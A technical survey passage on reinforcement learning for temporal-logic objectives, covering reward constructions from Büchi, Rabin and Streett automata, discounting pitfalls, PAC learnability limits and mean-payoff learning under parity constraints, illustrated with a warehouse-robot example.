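In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues avoid this by giving at most one reward per run. They begin with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has an initial part without accepting transitions and a deterministic final part. The agent chooses when to move from the initial part to the final part.

For the robot, such an automaton needs four states. It starts in "before". At some point the robot takes an extra action to declare that it has finished with the override station, which moves the automaton to "shelf next". Arriving at the shelf moves it to "dock next", and arriving at the dock moves it back to "shelf next". This return is the only accepting transition. The label "pit" at any time, or "override" after the declaration, leads to a dead state. A run meets all four requirements if and only if the declaration can be timed so that the automaton takes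 the accepting transition infinitely often.

The construction then adds a sink to the product MDP. At each accepting transition, the run ends in the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues with probability $\zeta$, where $0<\zeta<1$. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and nothing otherwise, so its expected total reward is its probability of reaching the sink. A program implements this by randomly choosing, with probability $1-\zeta$ at each accepting transition, to give the reward and end the training episode.

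The proof for probability one starts with a fixed memoryless policy on the product. This policy turns the model into a finite Markov chain, where every run settles into a bottom component.

- If the bottom component has an accepting transition, the run takes it again and again. Each time it ends in the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, so it reaches the sink with probability one.
- If the bottom component has no accepting transition, the run can never reach the sink from there. And if such a component is reachable at all, some finite path leads to it. Every accepting transition on that path lets the run continue with probability $\zeta>0$, so the run gets trapped with positive probability.

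The policy therefore reaches the sink with probability one exactly when it meets the objective with probability one, for every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. In the warehouse, a robot that always takes the long way reaches the sink with certainty. One that always takes the shortcut reaches it with probability

$$\frac{0.99\,(1-\zeta)}{1-0.99\,\zeta},$$

which is about 0.98 for $\zeta=0.5$ and 0.50 for $\zeta=0.99$. Both values are below one, but the second is much easier to tell from one.

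If no policy attains probability one, $\zeta$ matters even in theory, because a run can reach the sink through an accepting transition although it would have taken such transitions only a few times. The probability of reaching the sink then overstates the probability of meeting the objective by at most $(1-\zeta)f$, where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a bottom component. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, a $\zeta$ close enough to 1 ranks the best ones correctly, but how close it must be depends on the unknown MDP.

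The guarantee also assumes that the learner doesn't discount. According to Kazemi and colleagues, the usual practice is to solve the reachability problem by discounted learning with a large enough $\gamma$. But if we repeat the earlier warehouse calculation with the sink and discounting, every term containing $\zeta$ cancels, so the shortcut is optimal below the same thresholds as before. The long way is optimal for every $q>0$ only when $\gamma=1$.

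Without discounting, delay does not reduce the value. The robot can wait another step at the dock and still reach the sink with probability one, so "stay" and "go" have the same value, but a robot that always chose "stay" would receive no reward. Mungojerrie, Hahn and colleagues' implementation of the method, therefore chooses uniformly at random among all actions with the maximum value. For almost-sure objectives, this works by the same argument as the coin toss at the junction.

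The tool was tested on 21 models with up to 122 states, including both counterexamples to the Rabin reward. In 19 of the models, the highest attainable probability of satisfying the objective is one. A model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed that learning found the correct maximum in every case.

A further experiment shows how $\zeta$ affects learning in practice. In a model called "deferred", action $a$ starts a chain that is full of accepting transitions but ends in a dead end, while action $b$ starts a chain that has none but ends in a component that meets the objective. In theory $b$ is better for every $\zeta$. But with $\zeta=0.5$, twenty accepting transitions leave only about one chance in a million of reaching the dead end, so the difference between the actions is too small for a learner to detect. After 20,000 episodes with a small $\zeta$, Q-learning estimated that the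 two actions were equally good, and the resulting random choice met the objective with probability 0.5. Above a certain $\zeta$ the learned policy switched abruptly to $b$. The estimate for $a$ fell to its true value of zero only at $\zeta=0.9999$, where the agent needs on average ten thousand accepting transitions for a single reward.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the coin with a second discount factor $\gamma_B$ that applies only at accepting states. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$, and elsewhere the discount factor is $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, a run with $N$ accepting visits would have a total reward of $1-\gamma_B^N$, which is also its chance of ending in the sink under the coin scheme when $\zeta=\gamma_B$.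 The reward arrives more steadily than with a coin, but the guarantee again requires $\gamma$ to be close enough to 1 for the MDP in question.

### Automata whose choices an agent can make

The sink works with any Büchi automaton whose choices the agent can make well without seeing the future. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of meeting the objective. Deterministic automata have this property, and so do the limit-deterministic ones that the usual constructions produce, but an automaton that has to predict the next coin toss does not.

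A new automaton $\mathcal A$ is good for MDPs if it accepts the same sequences as an automaton $\mathcal B$ that is good for MDPs, and if one can respond to each move of $\mathcal B$, without knowing its later moves, with a move of $\mathcal A$ so that $\mathcal A$ accepts whenever $\mathcal B$ does. This is because an agent can work out the best choices for $\mathcal B$ and translate them one at a time into choices for $\mathcal A$.

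Hahn and colleagues use this test to justify "slim" automata, which have at most two moves to choose from at each step. A limit-deterministic automaton can have exponentially many moves into its final part, and a wrong one can't be undone. An algorithm that knows the whole model can find the right move with little computation by working backwards from the accepting transitions. A learner has to try the moves one by one, and in the experiments it did better with automata that had fewer wrong choices and let it correct them later.

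A Rabin automaton with $k$ pairs translates simply into a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. The new automaton consists of $k+1$ copies of the original. The agent starts in copy 0, which has no accepting states, and may move once to copy $i$, where the states of $L_i$ are accepting and those of $U_i$ lead to rejection. This fixes the grid example, since the robot can now see which cell it has landed in before it chooses a pair. The fix relies on there being no opponent. For games against an opponent, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) notes that reducing the objective to a single Rabin pair probably requires exponentially many states. Its own method combines the pairs differently and increases the number of states only linearly.

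### Streett pairs and a game of challenges

Streett pairs are harder to translate, because all of them must hold and each contains an "or". With $k$ pairs, an agent that commits in advance must choose one alternative from each, which gives $2^k$ combinations. Hahn and colleagues cite a result that a Büchi automaton equivalent to a deterministic Streett automaton with $n$ states and $k$ pairs may need $n\,2^{\Theta(k)}$ states, even if the Büchi automaton doesn't have to be good for MDPs.

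The robot's list doesn't cause this growth. Two of its pairs require the robot to visit a place only finitely often, and two require it to visit a place infinitely often. Each pair can be satisfied in only one way, so four automaton states are enough. The growth comes from having many pairs that can each be satisfied in two ways, such as "if orders keep arriving at a desk, the robot keeps serving it" for many desks.

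For such lists, the 2022 paper adds an imaginary opponent to the training. At some point the agent declares that it has reached a good end component. From then on, whenever the run visits a state of $L_i$, the opponent may challenge the agent to visit $U_i$. The challenge stands until the agent meets it or the opponent replaces it with another. The agent wins if it has made its declaration and no challenge stands forever. This winning condition is a Büchi condition.

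In a good end component, the agent can meet every challenge by visiting every state infinitely often. If the agent settles in a component that violates pair $i$, the opponent issues challenge $i$ and never withdraws it. With $k$ pairs, the game needs $k+2$ copies of the automaton: one for the time before the declaration, one for the times without a challenge, and one for each pair. Ten pairs therefore need 12 copies, compared with 1,024 combinations of choices. An automaton in which an opponent also makes choices is called alternating.

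The method also avoids the need for a policy with memory. At the junction, the robot's best action is "long way" if the current challenge is the shelf and "to dock" if it is the dock. Since the challenge is part of the state, a deterministic memoryless policy can win the game, and Q-learning finds policies of this kind.

The warehouse has no opponent, so the deployed robot must decide which challenge to answer. It orders the pairs by how long ago it last visited each $U_i$, and broadly follows the action learned for the pair whose $U_i$ it visited least recently. The exact rule includes only challenges from which the agent's chance of winning is still as high as it was before the declaration. With two targets, the order takes one bit to store, which gives the one-bit policy from the previous section. With $k$ pairs there are up to $k!$ orders, but the program needs to store only a list of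 $k$ numbers, and the learner never has to explore the orders.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the game has the same value as the original objective in every MDP, though they report no experiments. The proof doesn't extend to settings with a real opponent. Suppose the objective is that a certain event happens only finitely often, and a real opponent can cause it only once. The objective always holds, but the opponent can wait for the declaration, then cause the event and issue a challenge that nobody can meet.

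### Several targets, and preferences among policies

When all the requirements are Büchi objectives, a counter that tracks the targets in a fixed order is enough, and the agent earns a reward once per round. With many targets, rewards are then rare. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) uses a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets, and records which of them the run has visited recently. The agent earns a reward for visiting each set still missing from the record, in any order. This record can take up to $2^N$ values for $N$ targets, compared with $N$ for a counter.

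Designers often want to choose among the policies that meet a specification, for instance to save energy. In a lexicographic scheme, the agent first maximises the probability of meeting the specification and uses the ordinary reward only to decide between policies that do equally well. Under this scheme, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the dock and must visit the shelf infinitely often. It can get arbitrarily close to the highest discounted reward by waiting longer at the dock before its first trip, but it can't attain that reward, because it must eventually leave and earns nothing while away.

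The method of Hahn and colleagues (2023) learns policies that come arbitrarily close. Training has two phases. In the first, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and after each step the second phase begins with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor of the ordinary reward. Ending the first phase at random in this way has the same effect as discounting. In the second phase, the agent receives a large reward $f$ if it reaches a sink of the kind described above. Since the second phase can begin after any step, the agent would put this reward at risk if it lowered its chance of meeting the specification during the first.

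The amount $f$ must exceed the largest possible gain in ordinary reward divided by the smallest loss of probability that the agent might accept for it. If a one-time risk of one in a million can bring a gain of 10, $f$ must be above ten million. In nine case studies with up to 1,254 states, setting $f$ between 10 and 500 was enough. The learned values matched those that linear programs computed from the full models. For the office with the dangling wire, Q-learning took 165 seconds and 350,000 episodes to find a policy that patrols and leaves the wire alone.

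For average reward, a lexicographically best policy exists but may need infinite memory. The robot can wait at the dock for one step before its first trip, two before the second, and so on. It still visits the shelf infinitely often, and its average reward tends to the maximum of 1. With finite memory, it can only get close to 1. Kazemi and colleagues learn such a policy by interrupting the agent with a small probability $\beta$ at each step. After an interruption, the agent receives a lower reward on every step until it takes an accepting transition. In seven case studies, all the learned policies met the specification with probability one. In the example where the optimal policy needs infinite memory, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1.

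When each objective has its own probability threshold below one, the agent may have to accept a lower probability of meeting one objective to raise the probability of meeting another. Kazemi and colleagues describe a 2007 algorithm that decides whether a policy can meet all the thresholds, in time polynomial in the size of a known MDP. They note that such a policy may need both memory and randomisation. When every objective must hold with probability one, this trade-off doesn't arise, so a designer can combine all the objectives into one automaton and train the agent with one reward.

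### Average reward instead of discounting

Discounting caused the first failure in this section, so it is natural to maximise the long-run average reward per step instead. Differential Q-learning does this by replacing the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the best average. After each step it computes

$$\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

and adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. Its convergence proof requires a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The office robot's gamble can't occur in such an MDP, since no mistake is permanent.

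Kazemi and colleagues use this method for absolute liveness objectives. An objective belongs to this class if some run meets it and every such run still meets it when any finite beginning is put in front. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives on labels belong to the class, as does any satisfiable conjunction of its members. Safety objectives such as "never P" don't belong, and a warehouse with a pit also isn't communicating. The method could therefore teach the robot its other three requirements in a warehouse without the shortcut, but not all four in the original one.

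Even if the MDP is communicating, the product may not be, because the automaton can get stuck after a wrong choice. The construction therefore adds an action that resets the automaton, with a penalty $c<0$. Accepting transitions have reward 1, and all other transitions except resets have reward 0. If the penalty is large enough, an optimal memoryless policy on the product resets only finitely often. If the objective is also attainable, this policy has positive average reward wherever the run settles, so it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The steps before the last reset only add a finite prefix to an accepted run, and by assumption the run is still accepted with that prefix.

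The required penalty again depends on the MDP, since it must outweigh the reward even for policies that reset very rarely. The result also applies only to policies that are memoryless on the product. If a policy resets after one step, then after two more, then after three more, and so on, its average penalty tends to zero, so it can earn the maximum average reward while violating the objective.

The main advantage is that the agent can learn in a single run without returning to a starting state. Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the 2018 sink and with the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues, using 200 random settings of the learning parameters per method and task. Each trial lasted ten million steps with no restarts. On many tasks the two older methods failed with all 200 settings, while the new one succeeded with some settings on every task. When the older methods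 could restart regularly and all parameters were tuned by hand, no method was clearly the fastest. The new method was fastest on three of ten tasks. On a small frozen lake it took 1 second, compared with 20 and 10 for the older methods, but on a grid with 5,183 product states it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for each of the others.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* translates every objective an automaton can express, including safety, into average reward for every finite MDP. Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer then selects accepting end components that have only one action per state. In the warehouse, such a component is a fixed routine, such as endlessly repeating dock, junction, shelf and junction by the long way. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on the routine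 and, once the agent leaves it, 0 forever after. This rule is stricter than rewarding every step inside a good end component, which would also reward a robot for idling at the dock. Since every step on the routine earns the same reward, visit frequency no longer matters, and the average reward of a run is either 1 or 0. The machine is about as large as the Rabin automaton.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records those that have occurred in the run and selects the routines from that record. Until its first accident, a robot that uses the shortcut may earn 1 per step, because the record contains no transition from the shortcut to the pit. The accident adds that transition, the routine no longer qualifies, and the robot earns nothing from then on, so its long-run average is 0. In general, if a run keeps using an action, all of the action's possible outcomes occur with probability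 one, so the record eventually becomes complete for the actions that the run keeps using. As a result, the average reward of a policy never exceeds its probability of meeting the objective, and the best values of the two are equal. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability. But the machine needs a state for every possible record, and thirty possible transitions give over a billion records.

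The method learns from this reward by solving a sequence of discounted problems. At stage $k$ it uses the discount factor $1-1/k$ and an algorithm that finds a policy within $1/k$ of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the method returns is optimal for average reward, and therefore for the original objective.

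This solves the problem that no fixed discount factor suits every MDP, but only in the limit. For the simple reward of 1 per arrival at the shelf, the discount factor passes the critical threshold after stage 11 if the shortcut fails once in a hundred trips, and after about stage 111,000 if it fails once in a million. The learner can't tell which case applies, because it would need to know the probability of a failure it may never have seen.

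## What can be guaranteed from sampled experience

A robot that has taken the shortcut 100 times without an accident has little evidence that the shortcut is safe. If each trip ends in the pit with probability 0.01, the chance of 100 clean trips is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The robot needs about 690 trips to have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, and about 6.9 million if the probability of a fall is one in a million. The robot doesn't know this probability, and until the first fall its data look the same as they would if the shortcut were perfectly safe.

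### Probably approximately correct

In learning theory, an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a number $N$ such that after $N$ samples it returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For a temporal objective, the value of a policy is its probability of meeting the objective. So $\varepsilon$ bounds how far this probability may fall below the best, and $\delta$ bounds the risk that misleading samples lead to a worse policy.

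*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) applies this standard to linear temporal logic. It requires $N$ to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. $N$ may also depend on the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

Some algorithms for discounted reward meet this standard. Rewards far in the future hardly count, so an event too rare to show up in the sample has little effect on the total. In an infinite run, however, even a very rare event eventually happens if the agent keeps risking it.

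### Two models that no fixed sample can separate

Yang and colleagues prove the impossibility with a pair of models. In a warehouse version, the robot stands at a gate with two levers. In the first model, one lever opens the way to the shelf with probability $p$ per pull, the other opens a trapdoor with probability $p$ per pull, and otherwise nothing happens. The second model swaps the levers. The objective is to reach the shelf eventually, and in each model the robot can do so with probability one by always pulling the lever that opens the way.

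For any policy, the success probabilities in the two models add up to one. Sooner or later some pull has an effect, and the lever behind it is the right one in exactly one of the models. If $\varepsilon<1/2$, a policy can therefore be near-optimal in only one of them. As long as no pull has had an effect, both models produce the same data, so in at least one of them the learner then picks a near-optimal policy with probability at most one half. The chance that $N$ pulls have no effect is at least $(1-p)^N$. An algorithm that fails with probability at most $\delta$ in both models must therefore satisfy $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$, which means

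$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,300 pulls if $p=10^{-3}$ and 2.3 million if $p=10^{-6}$. No single $N$ works for every $p$. The bound holds even if the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state, which a physical robot usually lacks.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently prove a similar result for safety in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner produces a new policy after every step, and the PAC condition limits how many of these policies can fail to be near-optimal. In their construction, the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place. One place is perfectly safe, while the other has a tiny probability of a safety violation at each step, so an agent that stays there forever will violate safety with probability one.

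Suppose an algorithm produced at most $N$ bad policies with probability 0.9. We can make the tiny probability small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the first $2N+1$ samples contain no accident. Then, with probability at least 0.8, there are at most $N$ bad policies and no accident in those samples. If the same algorithm runs in a world where both places are safe, then with probability at least 0.8, most of its first $2N+1$ policies must be near-optimal for the model in which the first place is safe. With probability at least 0.8, most must also be near-optimal for the model in which the second is safe. No policy is near-optimal for both models, so these two events cannot occur together, yet their probabilities add up to at least 1.6, which is impossible.

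The same example limits the reward constructions of the previous section. A tiny change in the transition probabilities barely changes the discounted reward, but it can reduce the probability of staying safe from one to zero. Alur and colleagues show that no translation that takes at most one real step per simulated step can turn every safety objective into a discounted reward whose near-optimal policies are always near-optimal for safety. They extend this result to any bounded number of real steps.

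### Formulas with a horizon

Yang and colleagues also show that a formula is learnable in the PAC sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$ the first $H$ labels of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "Visit the shelf within the first hundred steps" is finitary. None of the robot's four requirements is finitary, and neither is "visit the shelf at least once in every hundred steps", because a run can break that deadline at any time.

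If a formula isn't finitary, some pattern of labels decides it one way when repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions a different ending would decide it the other way. For "dock infinitely often", one such pattern is a robot shuttling between dock and shelf. Doing this forever satisfies the requirement, but after any number of rounds the robot could still violate it by stopping at the junction for good. Yang and colleagues label the two lever models with the pattern and the alternative ending, which makes the formula equivalent to "reach the shelf", so the lower bound carries over.

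For a finitary formula, the learner can maximise a total reward over $H$ steps, using existing PAC algorithms. A designer could therefore replace "never P" with "no P in the first 10,000 steps" and get a guarantee, but only for those steps and only up to $\varepsilon$.

Yang and colleagues also tested several reward-based algorithms on the lever models, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. For every algorithm, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose as $p$ fell.

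### What a minimum transition probability adds

The lower bound disappears if the designer knows a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, a number below which no nonzero probability in the model can lie. A possible outcome then goes unseen in $N$ trials of its action with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^N\le e^{-p_{\min}N}$. If the model has at most $K$ possible outcomes in total, the learner observes all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$ once it has tried each action

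$$N=\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{p_{\min}}$$

times. The warehouse has ten state-action pairs and five places, so $K$ is at most 50. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, about 1,080 trials of each action are enough.

The learner then knows the support of every transition with 99.9 per cent confidence. The end-component analysis uses only these supports, so if they are correct, it returns a policy that meets all four requirements with probability exactly one, regardless of $\varepsilon$. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sample missed an outcome, in which case the policy may fail completely.

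If the best attainable probability is below one, the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published an algorithm for this in 2019, and Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, describe its main steps. For each outcome, the learner takes the observed frequency and subtracts the margin

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_P)}{2n}},$$

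where $n$ is the number of trials and $\delta_P$ the allowed probability of error. The reduced frequencies add up to less than one. To compute a lower bound on the value of a state, the learner treats the missing probability as certain failure, and for an upper bound it treats it as certain success.

For example, suppose the long way has reached the shelf on 621 of 690 attempts. With $\delta_P=0.001$, the margin is 0.074. The learner assigns probability 0.826 to success and 0.026 to another attempt, and leaves 0.148 unassigned. For a robot that keeps trying the long way, this bounds the probability of eventually reaching the shelf between 0.85 and 1. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, the learner can also conclude from the same 690 attempts, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that no third outcome exists, in which case the true probability is exactly 1. The learner can therefore use the support to decide whether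 a probability is one long before it could do so from the estimated probabilities.

End components cause a further difficulty. A robot can stay at the dock forever, so the dock's upper bound never has to drop below 1, whatever happens elsewhere. Merging each end component into a single state fixes this, but the learner can do so only if it is confident that no unseen outcome leads out of the component, which again requires $p_{\min}$. Yang and colleagues note that the algorithm can also stop after a fixed time and report the $\varepsilon$ it has reached, which may be an uninformative 1.

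According to *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* (Kretínský, Michel and colleagues, 2020), earlier algorithms required more than the 2019 algorithm, which needs only $p_{\min}$. A 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu required the number of states, the time the process takes to settle and the ability to restart simulations in any state. Another 2014 algorithm, by Brázdil and others, needed only the number of states and $p_{\min}$. Kretínský and colleagues consider knowing $p_{\min}$ a light assumption compared with knowing the whole graph.

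That is fair for a simulator, since a designer can look up the smallest probability in its code. For a physical robot, nobody can look up the probability of the rarest mechanical fault. If it might be as low as one in a million, the formula above requires about 11 million trials of each action. The trials also include falls into the pit, so a robot that learns in the real warehouse violates "never P" while it learns, and the guarantee covers only the policy it uses afterwards.

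### Settling times and distances

Other algorithms replace $p_{\min}$ with a quantity measured in steps. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi use a recurrence time $T$, which measures how quickly policies settle into their long-run behaviour. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give the resulting bound as

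$$\tilde O\big(|S|^3|A|\,T^3/\varepsilon^4\big)$$

samples in total, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The samples can come from ordinary runs, so the learner doesn't need a simulator that starts in any state.

A robot that shuttles between junction and shelf by the shortcut settles only when it falls into the pit. This takes about 200 steps on average if the risk per trip is 0.01, and two million if the risk is one in a million. A limit on settling times therefore also limits how rare a fall can be, and it may be no easier to know in advance than the risk itself. The bound is also far too large to use for deciding how many samples to collect. With five states, ten state-action pairs, $T=200$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is about $10^{18}$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

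Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. Palasamudram and colleagues list it among the quantities that make PAC learning possible. Markov's inequality shows why. If the average is $d$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the successful runs take longer than $d/\varepsilon$ steps. Ignoring everything after that point lowers the probability of reaching the target by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves a finite-horizon problem. For a single visit to the shelf by the long way, $d$ is 1.11, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the learner needs to consider only 111 steps.

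Designers are more likely to know how long a successful run takes than how rare the rarest failure is. But this guarantee is always approximate, which is too weak for endless requirements. The random sink of the previous section turns the robot's specification into a reachability problem. With a continuation probability of one half and a crash risk of one in a million, a robot that uses the shortcut on every trip reaches the sink with probability 0.999998. This policy would be acceptable for any realistic $\varepsilon$, yet it meets the original specification with probability zero.

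### The cost of the graph and the cost of the numbers

Wagner and colleagues study constrained recurrence. The agent must maximise the probability of visiting one set infinitely often, while visiting another infinitely often with at least a given probability. Their algorithm first identifies the maximal end components from samples, then merges each into a few states and solves an average-reward problem on the smaller model. For each state-action pair it needs

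$$\tilde O\Big(\frac1p+\frac B{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

samples, where $p$ is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities and $B$ limits the expected time until a deterministic memoryless policy reaches the states that it will keep visiting. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The first term is the number of samples needed to find the graph, and the second is the number needed to estimate the probabilities. In the warehouse, $p=0.01$ and $B=200$, and the shortcut is again the slowest case. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first term is 100 and the second is two million. A designer who only wants to know whether probability one is attainable, and by which policy, needs only the samples in the first term.

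The term $1/p$ remains even if $B$ is tiny. For example, a robot might stand at a junction with two doors that each open once in a million attempts. One leads to the shelf and the other to a cupboard, and both rooms lead straight back to the junction. Whichever door the robot keeps trying, it settles into its long-run behaviour within a step or so. If it keeps trying the first door, it visits the shelf infinitely often with probability one, and if it keeps trying the second, it never does. The robot can't tell the doors apart until one has opened. The difference matters less for average reward, because a reward collected once in a million attempts barely changes the average.

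Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Voloshin and others for the same problem without the constraint, which is $\tilde O(1/p_{\min}+|S|^2B/\varepsilon^4)$ per state-action pair. The second term of the new bound is smaller by a factor of $|S|^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 250,000 in this example.

### Earning a reward while meeting a parity objective

The agent may also have to learn during the single run on which it must meet its objective, rather than gather data first and receive a policy afterwards. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies this case. The agent knows the support of every transition and a minimum transition probability, but not the exact probabilities or the rewards. It must meet a parity objective and maximize its long-run average reward.

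Suppose the dock and the shelf each have a machine that the robot can operate while it stays there. Each operation takes one step and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. The robot doesn't know either machine's success probability. It would earn the highest average reward by staying at the better machine forever, but the specification requires it to visit both places infinitely often.

The robot can start by trying each machine about 1,200 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, both observed success rates are then within 0.05 of the true rates with probability at least 0.99, so the machine with the higher observed rate has a true rate within 0.1 of the best. The robot then repeats a cycle of 400 steps at this machine and one round trip by the long way. The trips take 4.1 steps on average and reduce the reward by about one per cent. If the estimates are wrong, the robot may work at the worse machine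 forever, but it still meets the specification with probability one because the round trip relies only on the known support.

Křetínský and colleagues prove that this works in general. In the next table, a component is good if its largest priority is even, and mixed if it is not good but contains a smaller good component. "Best" means the highest average reward compatible with the parity requirement, and $\gamma$ is an error probability the designer chooses. The first row comes from the 2020 paper.

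| Parity requirement | Memory | Average reward achieved |
|---|---|---|
| none | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability one |
| none | infinite | the best, with probability one |
| almost sure, good component | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability $1-\gamma$ |
| almost sure, good component | infinite | the best, with probability one |
| almost sure, mixed component | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability $1-\gamma$ |
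| sure, good component | infinite | the best, with probability $1-\gamma$ |
| sure, mixed component | infinite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability $1-\gamma$ |

With infinite memory, the robot can store all its statistics and keep returning to learning, with longer working phases in between. Its estimates become arbitrarily accurate, and the fraction of time it spends learning and travelling tends to zero.

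In a mixed component, infinite memory doesn't help. Suppose two work areas, each with its own dock and shelf, are connected only through the override station. The robot is allowed to visit the station only finitely often, so it must eventually commit to one area. It must base that choice on a finite sample, which may be misleading.

To meet a sure requirement, the agent tracks its visits to suitable states. If too many phases pass without one, it switches permanently to a policy that meets the requirement on every run. For the operator who wants regular signs of life, that policy keeps returning to the override station. Over time, the agent allows more phases to pass before switching, which keeps the total probability of switching below $\gamma$. In some models this probability can't be zero, so the reward guarantee can't hold with probability one.

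If the model has several maximal end components, the guarantee applies to whichever one the run ends up in. The agent can't guarantee that it will end up in the best one, because it may not be able to return from a component after trying it. The bound on the length of the learning phase is polynomial in $1/p_{\min}$ and $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of states, since an agent that explores at random may take exponentially long to reach a remote state.

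### Forgetting as a remedy

In 2018, Křetínský and colleagues claimed that a finite-memory agent couldn't get near-optimal reward with probability one, even without a parity objective. The 2020 paper refutes this with an agent that learns for a fixed number of steps, exploits what it has learned for a much longer fixed time, then deletes its statistics and starts again. If one learning phase in a hundred misleads the robot, it works at the wrong machine in only about one cycle in a hundred, losing at most about 0.01 of the average reward. If it learned only once and was misled, it would keep working at the wrong machine.

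The 2020 theorem doesn't include a parity objective, but its idea extends to a good component. In every learning phase, the agent has at least some fixed positive chance of visiting a state with the largest priority, so it visits such states infinitely often with probability one. It can therefore almost surely both meet the parity objective and get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, which improves on the third row of the table.

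An agent with finite memory still cannot guarantee exact optimality. Suppose one machine always earns 0.5, the other succeeds with unknown probability $x$, and the agent has $n$ memory values. If the agent can choose the first machine $n+1$ times in a row without giving the second a positive probability, then some memory value has occurred twice, so the agent repeats the same choices forever, which is suboptimal if $x=0.75$. Otherwise, it tries the second machine in a fixed positive fraction of steps forever, which is suboptimal if $x=0.25$.

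Kretínský and colleagues also tested learning phases that are too short for the rarest transition. In one model, the agent has to find a transition of probability 0.001 to reach a state where it can earn almost 1 per step. With learning phases of 1,000 steps, most of the 150 simulated runs missed this transition, and the average reward was 0.262. With a learning phase long enough for the true $p_{\min}$, the average could come as close to 1 as desired.

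The same paper allows the support to be only partly known. The designer lists the transitions that certainly exist and those that may exist. In the robot example, the shortcut is known to lead to the shelf sometimes, and it may also lead to the pit. The agent might be able to stay in a possible end component if the uncertain transitions turn out favourably, while a safe one can't be left whichever of those transitions exist. Around the dock, only the possible component includes the shortcut.

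An algorithm finds both kinds of component in polynomial time, but the designer has to choose between them. A robot that explores the possible component keeps trying the shortcut, and if the pit transition exists, it falls in with probability one. A robot that explores only the safe component avoids this risk but never learns whether the shortcut is harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the best average reward was 0.9. Almost all agents that explored the possible component ended in a trap where they earned 0.1, while agents that stayed in the safe component approached 0.3.

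### Guessing the minimum probability

Even if the designer knows no bound, an algorithm can converge in the limit. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm does so for all of linear temporal logic. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed in 2024 that one does, using the sequence of discounted problems described in the previous section. Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar result for reachability without rewards.

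In stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$ and takes enough samples to find, under that assumption, a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best with error probability at most $2^{-k}$. The assumption is wrong in the early stages but true from some stage on. A finite model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap between the optimal value and the value of a non-optimal policy. Once $2^{-k}$ is below this gap, any such policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best is optimal. As with the discounted problems, the error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

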